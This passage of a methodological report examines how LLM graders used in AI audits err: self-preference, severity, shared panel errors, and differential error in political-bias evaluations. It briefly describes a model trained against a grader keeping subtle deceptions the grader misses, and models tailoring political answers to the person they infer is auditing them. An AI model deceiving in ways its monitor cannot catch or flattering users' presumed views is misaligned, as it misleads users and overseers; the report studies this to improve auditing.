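Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one reply that met a criterion and one that broke it. The grader judged both replies correctly in 38% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44%, and got both wrong in 18%. Coin tosses would give 25%, 50% and 25%. In the second test, they kept the reply the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in only 17% of cases for one model's replies and 32% for another's. Mostly, the grader marked the reply as failing both the criterion and its opposite.

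This is strong evidence against one small, old grader but weak evidence about current ones. Another small model wrote the test replies and the reversed criteria, so some of the grader's apparent mistakes may be faults in the test material, even though the researchers checked it by hand. Either test would be easy to repeat with a better grader.

The invented audit applies the same six rules to every reply, so the rubric's text can't predict which replies get a yes, but the user's prompt might. To check this, the auditor can give the grader only the prompt and the rubric and ask it to guess the label. If the grader guesses yes for prompts about abortion, and also wrongly flags neutral replies to those prompts, it is probably relying on the topic. Lin's blank answer sheets test only whether a grader notices that an answer is missing.

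### The grader's own replies

Models may favour their own replies because the style is familiar, or because the same training shaped both the reply and the standard for judging it. This bias is hard to measure, since a model's own replies may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other graders also rated them best.

Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so the study does not yet show which rankings were right.

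Hiding who wrote the answers doesn't remove the bias. It appeared in the main test, where the models weren't given the authors' names, and revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. Without the scoring criteria, the bias was almost the same, averaging 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found more mixed results using 20 models and 100 general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer out of 10. The researchers kept pairs with scores within 0.25 points of each other and treated them as equally good. Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline rate of how often it chose a given answer both times when other models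 had written both.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

The two studies tested different models and also measured self-preference differently. Suppose that every grader gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, and one model uses a lot of them. That model will rank its own answers highly, but the other models will too, so Ansari and colleagues' measure cancels the effect. Yang and colleagues' measure counts it as self-preference. Their baseline corrects only for position bias, although they argue that it removes general tastes in style. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer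 as the target, so it should be about half the rate at which the model gives the same verdict in both orders.

The paired answers may also not have been equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Some of the negative results may therefore come from models whose answers were scored too high. Three human experts agreed with the method on whether answers were equal in 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs, which is reassuring but does not rule out such errors.

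The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether a detailed rubric helps. Yang and colleagues cut self-preference by 31.5% on average by making the grader choose the better answer on each of five criteria and taking the majority. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the grader scored five criteria but could then ignore those scores in its ranking. A rubric probably limits self-preference more when it determines the verdict, but it doesn't remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes/no criteria.

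Author labels may matter more in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that ten graders' apparent preference for their own answers disappeared under controls, but that labels saying who wrote an answer could bias scores in either direction. An auditor can check for this bias by having the grader score the same answers under several false author names.

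Choosing a different model from the same developer may not help much. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four developers, and found that models ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers say that it can't separate family preference from self-preference. But a rough estimate is possible. Let s be a model's preference for its own answer and t its preference for its sibling's, both relative to outsiders. If the family figure weights all rankings equally, then

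(s + t)/2 = 1.27 and s − t/7 = 1.22.

The second equation contains t/7 because one of the seven other graders is the sibling. The solution is s ≈ 1.39 and t ≈ 1.16, so most of the bias would carry over to the sibling. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found a similar pattern among models based on Qwen, where nine of 12 pairings were positive.

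All of these studies measured judgments of quality. A model that ranks its own answers too highly may or may not overlook its own deception, so an auditor has to test the grader on the behaviour being audited.

### Severity

Some graders are stricter than others, which can hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other graders did. But it ranked them 2.22 places higher than the others did, so it must have graded every answer strictly and its own less strictly.

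Auditors can test whether a grader favours its own model by having a second grader score the same replies and comparing the averages. Suppose grader A gives its own model's replies an average of 3.5 and other models' replies 3.0, while grader B gives the same two sets 4.2 and 4.1. Grader A is 0.7 points stricter than B on its own model's replies and 1.1 points stricter on the rest, so it favours its own model by 0.4 points relative to B.

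This comparison shows whether the graders are interchangeable. An auditor who used grader B last year and grader A this year would report a fall in scores even if the replies were identical. Human labels are needed to determine which grader has the right standard.

### A minimum protocol

*Reliability without Validity* recommends five steps before anyone relies on a grader:

1. Report kappa or alpha beside any percentage agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
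2. Grade every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the grader at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the software can't return a stored answer.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on human preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

These are good habits, but the last step is oddly narrow. Position bias does just as much harm in a grader with a repeatability of 0.90, and a limit of 0.10 would let one position win 60% of the time. The protocol also applies only to graders that compare pairs, and has no test for scale direction, self-preference or severity.

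The invented audit would need its own version of these tests. The auditor could run the grader on the 600 human-labelled replies three times as normal, then once with each of four changes: the labels in the other order, padding added, the question reversed, and the reply removed. Running a second grader once would bring the total to 4,800 gradings, which would cost roughly $2 to $20 at the prices given earlier for 10,000 replies. The labelled replies can replace public benchmarks, since the auditor needs to know how the grader performs on this task.

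### Using several graders

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of graders from different model families. A panel can remove a lot of error if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each mislabel 10% of replies, independently. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens for

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of replies.

Now suppose that each grader still mislabels 10% of replies, but all three mislabel the same 6%, perhaps because those replies quote an opinion without endorsing it. The other mistakes remain independent. The majority is then wrong on 6.5% of replies. Even a hundred graders that shared this error couldn't bring the figure below 6%, because voting can't correct a mistake that every grader makes.

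Worse, the panel with shared errors looks more trustworthy because its graders agree more often. Two graders with independent errors agree on 82% of replies, while two that share errors in this way agree on 92%, although all four are equally accurate.

Real graders probably share many of their errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest, and human labels are the best way to measure the overlap. If two graders are each wrong on 10% of 600 labelled replies and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about six. In the example with shared errors, both would be wrong on about 37. The auditor should include replies on which the panel was unanimous, because having people read only the split votes, a common way to save money, would miss nearly all of the shared errors.

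Self-preference can also affect a panel's ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in Ansari and colleagues' average ranking, at 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's ranking of its own answers, which was one of eight votes, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, and the two would swap places.

An auditor can exclude each model, and preferably its whole family, from grading that model's replies. But then different panels grade different models, and differences in the panels' severity can affect the comparison. For instance, GPT-5.6 Terra, which scores strictly, would grade Claude models but not GPT models. A fixed panel from developers with no model in the audit avoids both problems, if the auditor can find good enough graders.

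### When the audited model learned from the grader

A developer may train the audited model on text that the grader wrote, which teaches the model the grader's style and perhaps its assumptions. The model then resembles those in the grader's own family, and the family results above suggest that the grader may favour it. Hiding model names from the grader won't prevent this, because the similarity is in the text.

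The second way is more troubling for a behavioural audit. A developer may use the grader's scores as a reward, so that training discourages only what the grader flags. Suppose that a model deceives the user in 100 of 1,000 replies, and that the grader catches all 80 crude deceptions but misses all 20 subtle ones. Training then reduces the crude deceptions to eight and leaves the 20 subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
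|---|---|---|
| True rate of deception | 10% | 2.8% |
| Rate the grader reports | 8% | 0.8% |
| Share of deceptions it catches | 80% | 29% |

The model has improved, but by less than the grader's scores indicate. The grader hasn't changed, yet it now misses most of the remaining deception. Any measurement of the grader's accuracy on the earlier version of the model would no longer apply. A comparison with another developer's model would also be unfair if that model had the original mix of deceptions, because the grader would catch 80% of them.

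Repeating the run, swapping the order and padding the replies would not reveal this. The auditor needs fresh human labels for replies from each audited model, including replies that the grader passed. With only 28 deceptions per 1,000 replies, people must read many replies to find them. A second grader that wasn't used in the training can help people find the subtle cases, if it doesn't miss the same ones as the first. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to be sure which graders qualify.

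## How grader bias distorts findings about a model's stance

Suppose the chatbot in the invented audit treats both political sides identically, stating a view of its own in 10% of its replies whether the prompt leans left or right. The grader catches 90% of these views on both sides. But it also wrongly flags some replies that state no view: 2% of those to left-leaning prompts and 12% of those to right-leaning prompts.

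| | Left-leaning prompts | Right-leaning prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies that state a view | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Views the grader catches | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Other replies it flags | 90 | 540 | 630 |
| Rate it reports | 10.8% | 19.8% | 15.3% |
| Agreement with correct labels | 97.2% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The audit would report that the chatbot gives its opinions almost twice as often in reply to right-leaning prompts. The whole nine-point gap comes from differential error, a difference in the grader's error rate between the groups being compared. With 5,000 replies per side, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7.6 to 10.4 points, so the false finding would be statistically significant.

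### Why overall agreement hides the problem

An auditor who checked this grader against perfect human labels would find 92.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.67, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. But these pooled figures depend only on how many errors the grader makes, not on which side they fall. A grader that wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies on both sides would also make 630 false flags and have the same agreement and kappa. It would report a rate of 15.3% for each side, which is too high but shows no gap between them.

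If p is the true rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the rate it reports is

r = sp + f(1 − p).

If a grader flags a fraction s of true cases and a fraction f of other replies, and these rates are the same for both groups, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). As long as s is greater than f, the group with the higher true rate also has the higher reported rate, but grading errors shrink the gap. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.07, true rates of 2% and 10% become reported rates of 8.7% and 15.3%, so a fivefold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

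Unequal error rates can reverse the direction of a measured difference. Suppose the chatbot states a view in 15% of its replies to left-leaning prompts and 10% of those to right-leaning ones. The first grader's scores would put these rates at 15.2% and 19.8%. If the true rate for right-leaning prompts stayed at 10%, the true rate for left-leaning prompts would have to be above 20% for the measured rates to be equal.

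An auditor can detect a difference this large by splitting the human-labelled sample by side. Of 600 labelled replies, about 270 on each side would state no view, and the grader would wrongly flag about five of those on the left and 32 on the right. Smaller differences are harder to detect. False positive rates of 2% and 4% would produce about five and 11 false flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet they would create a false gap of 1.8 points. An auditor would need about 1,100 replies without a view from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in rates.

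The grader can make errors like these without having political opinions. Suppose it mistakes 30% of requested essays for the chatbot's own opinion, whichever side they argue for, and makes no other false flags. If essays make up 7% of the left-side replies in which the chatbot gives no view of its own, and 40% of those on the right, the grader's false positive rate is about 2% on the left and 12% on the right. Giving both sides the same mix of tasks would remove this cause.

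### How a grader misreads a stance

The right label for a reply often depends on what the user asked for. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, concludes that neutrality is a property of the prompt and the reply together. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which the grader first sorts prompts into types, each with its own standard of neutrality. The types include factual questions, requests to argue a position, loaded prompts with false premises or insulting wording, and questions about what people should do.

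A grader without such a procedure may treat an argument written on request as an endorsement. A speech against gun control should be one-sided if the user asked for one. OpenAI's rubric allows for this by penalising one-sided coverage only when the user has not requested it. The invented audit's rule on requested writing has the same purpose, but it works only if the grader applies it equally to speeches it agrees with and speeches it disagrees with.

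Graders can also mistake a refusal for opposition. A chatbot that won't write an essay arguing for a border wall may be following a general policy on political persuasion, so the refusal doesn't show that it opposes the wall. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical documentation for its paired-prompts test, tells the grader to score compliance separately from whether the model seems to agree with what it writes. In that test, caveats and apologies don't count as refusals.

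How an auditor counts refusals can change a headline figure considerably. Suppose a model is asked to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy 100 times. It picks the left-wing policy 48 times and the right-wing policy 12 times, and refuses 40 times. Its left-wing share is 80% if the auditor drops the refusals, 68% if each refusal counts as half a choice for each side, and 48% if each counts as a rejection of the left-wing policy.

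Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to treat refusals when they placed models on a political map in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They counted Claude Opus 4.7's refusals as an even split between the two policies, which may have moved the model towards the centre. They left Gemini 3.1 Pro off the map because it refused nearly all of the closest choices.

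A hedged reply can look neutral while still conveying a view. Phan and colleagues point out that the order of clauses matters. For example, "the speech went down well, but it contained controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same clauses reversed. A model can also look neutral by hedging everything, which treats both sides equally but helps neither.

To detect uniform hedging, Phan and colleagues scored framing and helpfulness separately. They asked models to both praise and criticise each topic in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, using matching requests. The framing score measured how similar the rhetoric was across a pair, and the helpfulness score measured how substantively the model helped. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3%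 to 52.4%. An auditor who measured only framing would have reported a large gain in neutrality.

The measure that Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency" is the average helpfulness of individual replies, so it doesn't show whether a model helps both sides equally. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that gave both sides partial help. Auditors also need to report the average for each side.

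Factual corrections are harder to grade, because people also disagree about them. If a user asks why crime has doubled in a city where it has fallen, an accurate reply has to reject the premise, and a grader may read that as siding with the other party. If false premises are more common in either the left-wing or the right-wing prompts, this mistake produces differential error even when the grader makes it at the same rate for false premises from both sides.

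Accuracy and balance can conflict in Anthropic's test. Its grader checks whether two opposing arguments have similarly strong evidence, including statistics and expert testimony. When the evidence favours one side, an honest model may fail this test, and a model that exaggerates the weaker case could pass. OpenAI's definition of dismissing a user's viewpoint excludes factual disagreement, but the grader still has to decide which disagreements are factual.

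### Evidence that graders lean

Little direct evidence exists about graders' political errors. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify the politics of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. At those rates, a grader given 1,000 articles of each extreme would correctly identify 192 far-left articles and 20 far-right ones.

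Both detection rates are very low, so these models would be poor graders of extremism regardless of their political lean. They may have labelled many far-right articles as merely right-leaning, which is a smaller mistake than calling them neutral. News articles also differ from chatbot replies. The result is still a good reason to measure sensitivity separately for each side.

Other studies have tested consistency, which is easier to measure. *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) tested several models from 2023 and 2024 against 33 people, most of them academics working in Europe. The models rated political leaning more consistently than the people did. But they rated only 25 political sentences, and many had an obvious leaning, such as one praising universal healthcare. Ratings of such sentences reveal little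 about how a grader handles a hedge or a correction.

A grader can correlate well with human ratings and still be biased, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, the average scores of three graders correlated at 0.626 with the average human ratings of the same 100 replies. The researchers chose replies from the experimental condition where the graders agreed least, so the correlation may be higher in other conditions.

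An auditor can test a grader for political bias more directly by hiding or swapping the political side. *Poli-Bias* used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade how models treated countries in conflict, then masked the countries' identities and graded the replies again. The scores changed only slightly, which suggests the results did not depend much on the grader's attitudes to particular countries.

Masking is less useful in the invented audit, because a grader can tell which side an argument about abortion or gun control supports even without party names. The auditor could instead write 200 pairs of replies that differ only in their politics. For example, one reply might say "this ban is cruel" about an abortion ban, and the other might say the same about a gun ban. If the grader labels one side's replies "yes" more often, it is probably politically biased. The auditor should also include neutral replies,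 because a grader with equal sensitivity on both sides can still have unequal false positive rates.

### Anthropic's test of six models

Anthropic's paired-prompts evaluation, published in November 2025, directly compares the replies to two opposing prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of task, such as an essay or a funny story, so the two sides have the same mix of tasks. For each of the 1,350 pairs, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses whether the first reply is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

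Two other measures score each reply from 1 to 5, one for refusal and the other for how much the reply acknowledges opposing perspectives. Both add the grader's probabilities for scores of 4 and 5, then use the same cut-off of 0.5 to decide whether the reply counts. Anthropic reported the following results. A dash means its text gives no exact figure.

| Model | Even-handed | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
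|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equally even-handed. That seems right, since their scores differ by only three points and the models ran under different conditions. The Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 had system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while GPT-5 and Gemini did not, and Anthropic says such prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. Less than two weeks after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from below Llama 4 to just above Grok 4.

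The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama 4's 66% means that the grader found one reply better in about a third of pairs, but the better replies could have gone mostly to Democrats, mostly to Republicans or equally to both. Anyone who reruns the test can use the grader's answers to count how often each side got the better reply.

The grader's idea of the political centre matters less when it compares paired replies, because it doesn't have to place either one on a left–right scale. But it still has to judge which argument is more persuasive. If it tends to rate left-wing arguments as more persuasive, it may score two equally good replies as unequal, or score a pair as equal when the right-wing reply is better.

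### What agreement between graders can establish

Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the other two graders, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 92% and 94% of the time, but the agreement is weaker after correcting for chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1. It notes that most pairs were even-handed, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

The uneven pairs matter most to an audit of bias. If Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each called 10% of pairs uneven, 92% agreement would mean that both flagged the same 6% and each flagged another 4% alone. Each would then have agreed with only 60% of the other's uneven ratings. The 10% is an assumption, but it implies a kappa of 0.56, very close to the published value.

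The 85% agreement between people is hard to interpret without knowing how often they called a pair uneven. In the earlier worked example, the same agreement gave a kappa of 0.70 for a common behaviour and 0.17 for a rare one. Anthropic doesn't report a kappa for people or, more importantly, how often the grader agreed with them.

Anthropic also correlated the graders' overall scores for each model. The table gives the correlations with Sonnet 4.5's scores.

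| Second grader | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | above 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concludes that the results don't depend strongly on the grader. But with six models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.98. Llama 4 also scores so far below the other five that the correlation could be high even if the graders disagreed about the order of those five. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered Sonnet 4.5's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's answers as closely as possible, so some of the agreement on that measure comes from the adjustment.

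The graders differed most on Llama 4, and GPT-5 accepted some neutral-sounding replies that didn't engage with the request. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 also accepted pairs in which both sides got help but one argument had more depth, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. GPT-5 seems to have put more weight on whether both sides got a helpful answer, and Claude on whether the answers were equally good.

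This disagreement affects what the audit can claim about Llama 4, because the model's score depends partly on how much inequality in quality the rubric allows. Neither grader is wrong until the rubric specifies that amount. Anthropic found this difference between the graders only by reading the disputed replies.

Agreement between graders can show that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, and that the instructions are clear enough for different models to follow. But graders that agree may still share a wrong interpretation, or make more mistakes on one political side than the other.

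### Newer models and more graders

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company also said three outside organisations were helping it review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

Phan and colleagues ran the public version of the test themselves and got 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. The five-point difference for Opus 4.7 may come from their use of GPT-5.5 as the grader or from the system prompt, which they seem to have left out. The much larger difference between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 could have the same causes, or the newer model could really be less even-handed.

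Other researchers have reused the 1,350 pairs with a Claude grader. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied a model's training examples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the result. The researchers warn that the grader may favour the style of a related model, so they treat the higher score as evidence that the model improved, but not of how much.

Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same replies on their own framing measure. Each column of the table gives one grader's scores, and higher scores mean more similar treatment of the two sides.

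| Audited model | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 37.9% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 33.1% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 29.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 26.9% | 34.6% | 26.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 24.1% |

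Phan and colleagues' claim that the graders preserve the ranking of models holds for their main result but not among these six models. All four graders put the model they had trained for consistency well ahead of the six, but GPT-5.5 beats Grok 4.3 by 12.8 points when GPT-5.5 is the grader and loses by 3.0 points when Gemini is. A newspaper reporting which of the two treats politics more evenly could get either answer by choosing the grader.

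Self-preference doesn't explain the reversal well, since Claude and DeepSeek also scored GPT-5.5 about 10 points ahead. Gemini is the exception, but without human labels nobody can tell whether its scores are more accurate than the other graders'.

### OpenAI's five-part evaluation

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scores each reply on the five kinds of bias described earlier and gives an overall score from 0 to 1.

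The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the older GPT-4o and o3. All four stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts, but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Bias usually took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's slant. Strongly charged liberal prompts had a larger effect on bias than strongly charged conservative ones.

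OpenAI says it used reference replies to check the grader's accuracy while refining the instructions, but it doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people or give results from a second grader. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the four models tested, so some of the improvement over the older models could be due to self-preference.

The difference between liberal and conservative prompts could arise because the grader makes more errors on one side than the other. A grader that detected left-wing exaggeration more easily than right-wing exaggeration would produce the same pattern even if the replies were equally biased. The finding may well be correct, but readers can't check it without human labels for both sides.

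OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies show political bias is more informative about the grader's false positives than about the cases it missed. The reported rate includes false positives, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.01% of ordinary replies. But if it caught only half of the biased replies, the true rate could be nearly twice the reported one.

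### Letting people judge instead

One objection to all of these tests is that a model with a political slant can't reliably measure slant. It may use its own position as the centre and rate models that share it as unbiased. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) goes further and argues that no neutral point exists, because moderate opinions are political positions too. On that view, every grader measures distance from a point somebody chose.

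The developers' case for automated grading is mainly practical. Anthropic says checking thousands of prompts by hand would take too much work, and OpenAI wants to apply the same measure to any model and track changes over time. Anthropic also argues that automated grading is more consistent, because models from different companies agreed with each other more often than people did. It has published its prompts and grading instructions, and concedes that other graders might produce different scores.

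Scale and openness are advantages because critics can rerun the test, as Phan and colleagues did. But consistency doesn't resolve the objection, since models trained on similar text could share the same slant. The argument about neutral points also applies to human graders, which is a reason to ask people from several political groups and report their answers separately rather than rely on one supposedly neutral judge.

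Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured perceived slant in a large survey that Polarization Research Lab announced in May 2025. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies in the survey, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as for Google's, and second strongest for models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Average ratings of models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

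Psychologists have often found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions see balanced coverage as biased against them. This could explain why Republicans saw a left-wing slant, but it can't easily explain why Democrats saw one too. The agreement between the parties is therefore better evidence of a left-wing slant than either party's ratings alone.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defined a neutral reply as one that both sides of an issue approve of equally and as much as possible. They collected 200 politically varied prompts from Reddit on 20 American issues, and 7,434 people rated replies from five companies' models. Participants first gave their own position on each issue, so the researchers could group them by those positions rather than by party.

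The table shows average approval of each model's ordinary replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row covers replies GPT-5.4 wrote when told to give each side a short paragraph.

| Replies | Liberal side | Conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

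GPT and Llama had the largest gaps here and also scored lowest in Anthropic's test, which mildly supports Anthropic's grader. But the two studies used different GPT versions, and with only five companies, the same two would come last by chance one time in ten.

Grok's average is nearly equal because large differences between issues cancel out. Its replies did better with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes. A pooled kappa can hide opposite errors in a similar way. An auditor who reports one figure for a model's stance should therefore also report the results by topic.

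Stray and colleagues criticise the company tests as proprietary, limited to American liberals and conservatives, and unchecked by human evaluation. "Proprietary" is too strong for Anthropic's test, because the company released its data and instructions. The criticism about human evaluation is largely fair, because neither company has published a comparison between its political grader and human ratings.

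Surveys don't provide perfect reference labels either, because approval is different from accuracy or balance. A reader may disapprove of a reply simply because it mentions the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced replies than for replies written from their own side. One participant rejected a balanced reply on school vouchers because they thought the question didn't have two sides.

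Surveys are also slow, and Hall told Harrison that running them regularly costs too much. He suggested training models on the answers of small groups of users, but said in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Stray and colleagues similarly propose simulated respondents, checked against their survey data. A grader of this kind would need to predict each side's ratings equally well, or it would bring back the differential error that the survey avoided.

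Expert labels are a cheaper compromise. *NewsBench* chose its graders using about 300 expert-labelled items for neutrality and 200 for political lean, then tested the graders on about 160 and 100 new items, respectively. That is more human checking than Anthropic or OpenAI has published, but too little to detect many differences in grader error between political sides. With 50 neutral replies per side, a grader with false positive rates of 2% and 12% would wrongly flag about one reply on one side and six on the other. If the two rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

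### When the asker changes the answer

Even a perfect grader can only score the replies the audit collects, and a model may reply differently depending on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), using 30,990 responses from six models. They used multiple-choice questions from three political questionnaires, so no automated grader had to interpret the replies. For the largest set of questions, they compared each model's choices with Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys.

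The questions came either with no introduction or with a sentence in which the user claimed an identity, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table gives results for the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most, with ranges across the six models.

| Stated identity | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
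| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative identity reduced the share by 28 to 62 points and moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side. The progressive identity raised it by only 10 to 17 points. Törnberg and Schimmel say the conservative shift was eight times larger, measured by the distance between the model's answers and the survey answers. The difference is probably partly a ceiling effect, since models that already agree with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions have less room to move left.

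A follow-up experiment suggests that the models don't treat an anonymous question as neutral. Before answering 30 of the most partisan questions, they had to say which answer the user wanted to hear. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the user's identity wasn't stated, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely user, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

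Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure how a model accommodates the person it infers is running the audit. The models may instead have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. They accept that this may explain some of the shift, but argue that it can't explain why the models expected a Democratic answer when the prompt mentioned no identity. They also caution that a model's account of what the user wants may not reflect what produced its answer.

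The researchers also report that models that leaned further left when no user identity was given shifted further right for the conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80, which they call a sign of accommodation. This argument is weaker because there were only six models, so the 95% interval for the correlation just includes zero. Both quantities also include the model's starting position, which alone can produce a correlation. The main result doesn't depend on this argument, because all six models moved in the same direction and repeated runs gave similar results.

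The left-wing lean of the default answers is real for several kinds of user. Introducing the user as an academic auditor changed the results by no more than five points, and in a smaller test, a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" also got answers close to the default. But the lean doesn't predict what a self-described conservative will see.

The choice of questions can distort a result in a similar way. Törnberg and Schimmel found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and as left-wing on only 20. A model that agreed with every statement would score right of centre. The models scored left of centre anyway, so the imbalance can't explain their lean, but it would affect comparisons between models that differ in how readily they agree.

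In the invented audit, human labels can separate grader error from a real change in the replies. If the grader reports 10.8% for left-leaning prompts and 19.8% for right-leaning ones, but human annotators find 10% for both, the grader created the gap. If the annotators also find about 20% for right-leaning prompts, the chatbot's behaviour differs. The auditor could then send each prompt three times, once with no stated identity, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. If the gap follows the user's stated party rather than the slant of the prompt, the chatbot is probably tailoring its replies to the user's apparent identity.

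## Correcting automated scores with a sample of human labels

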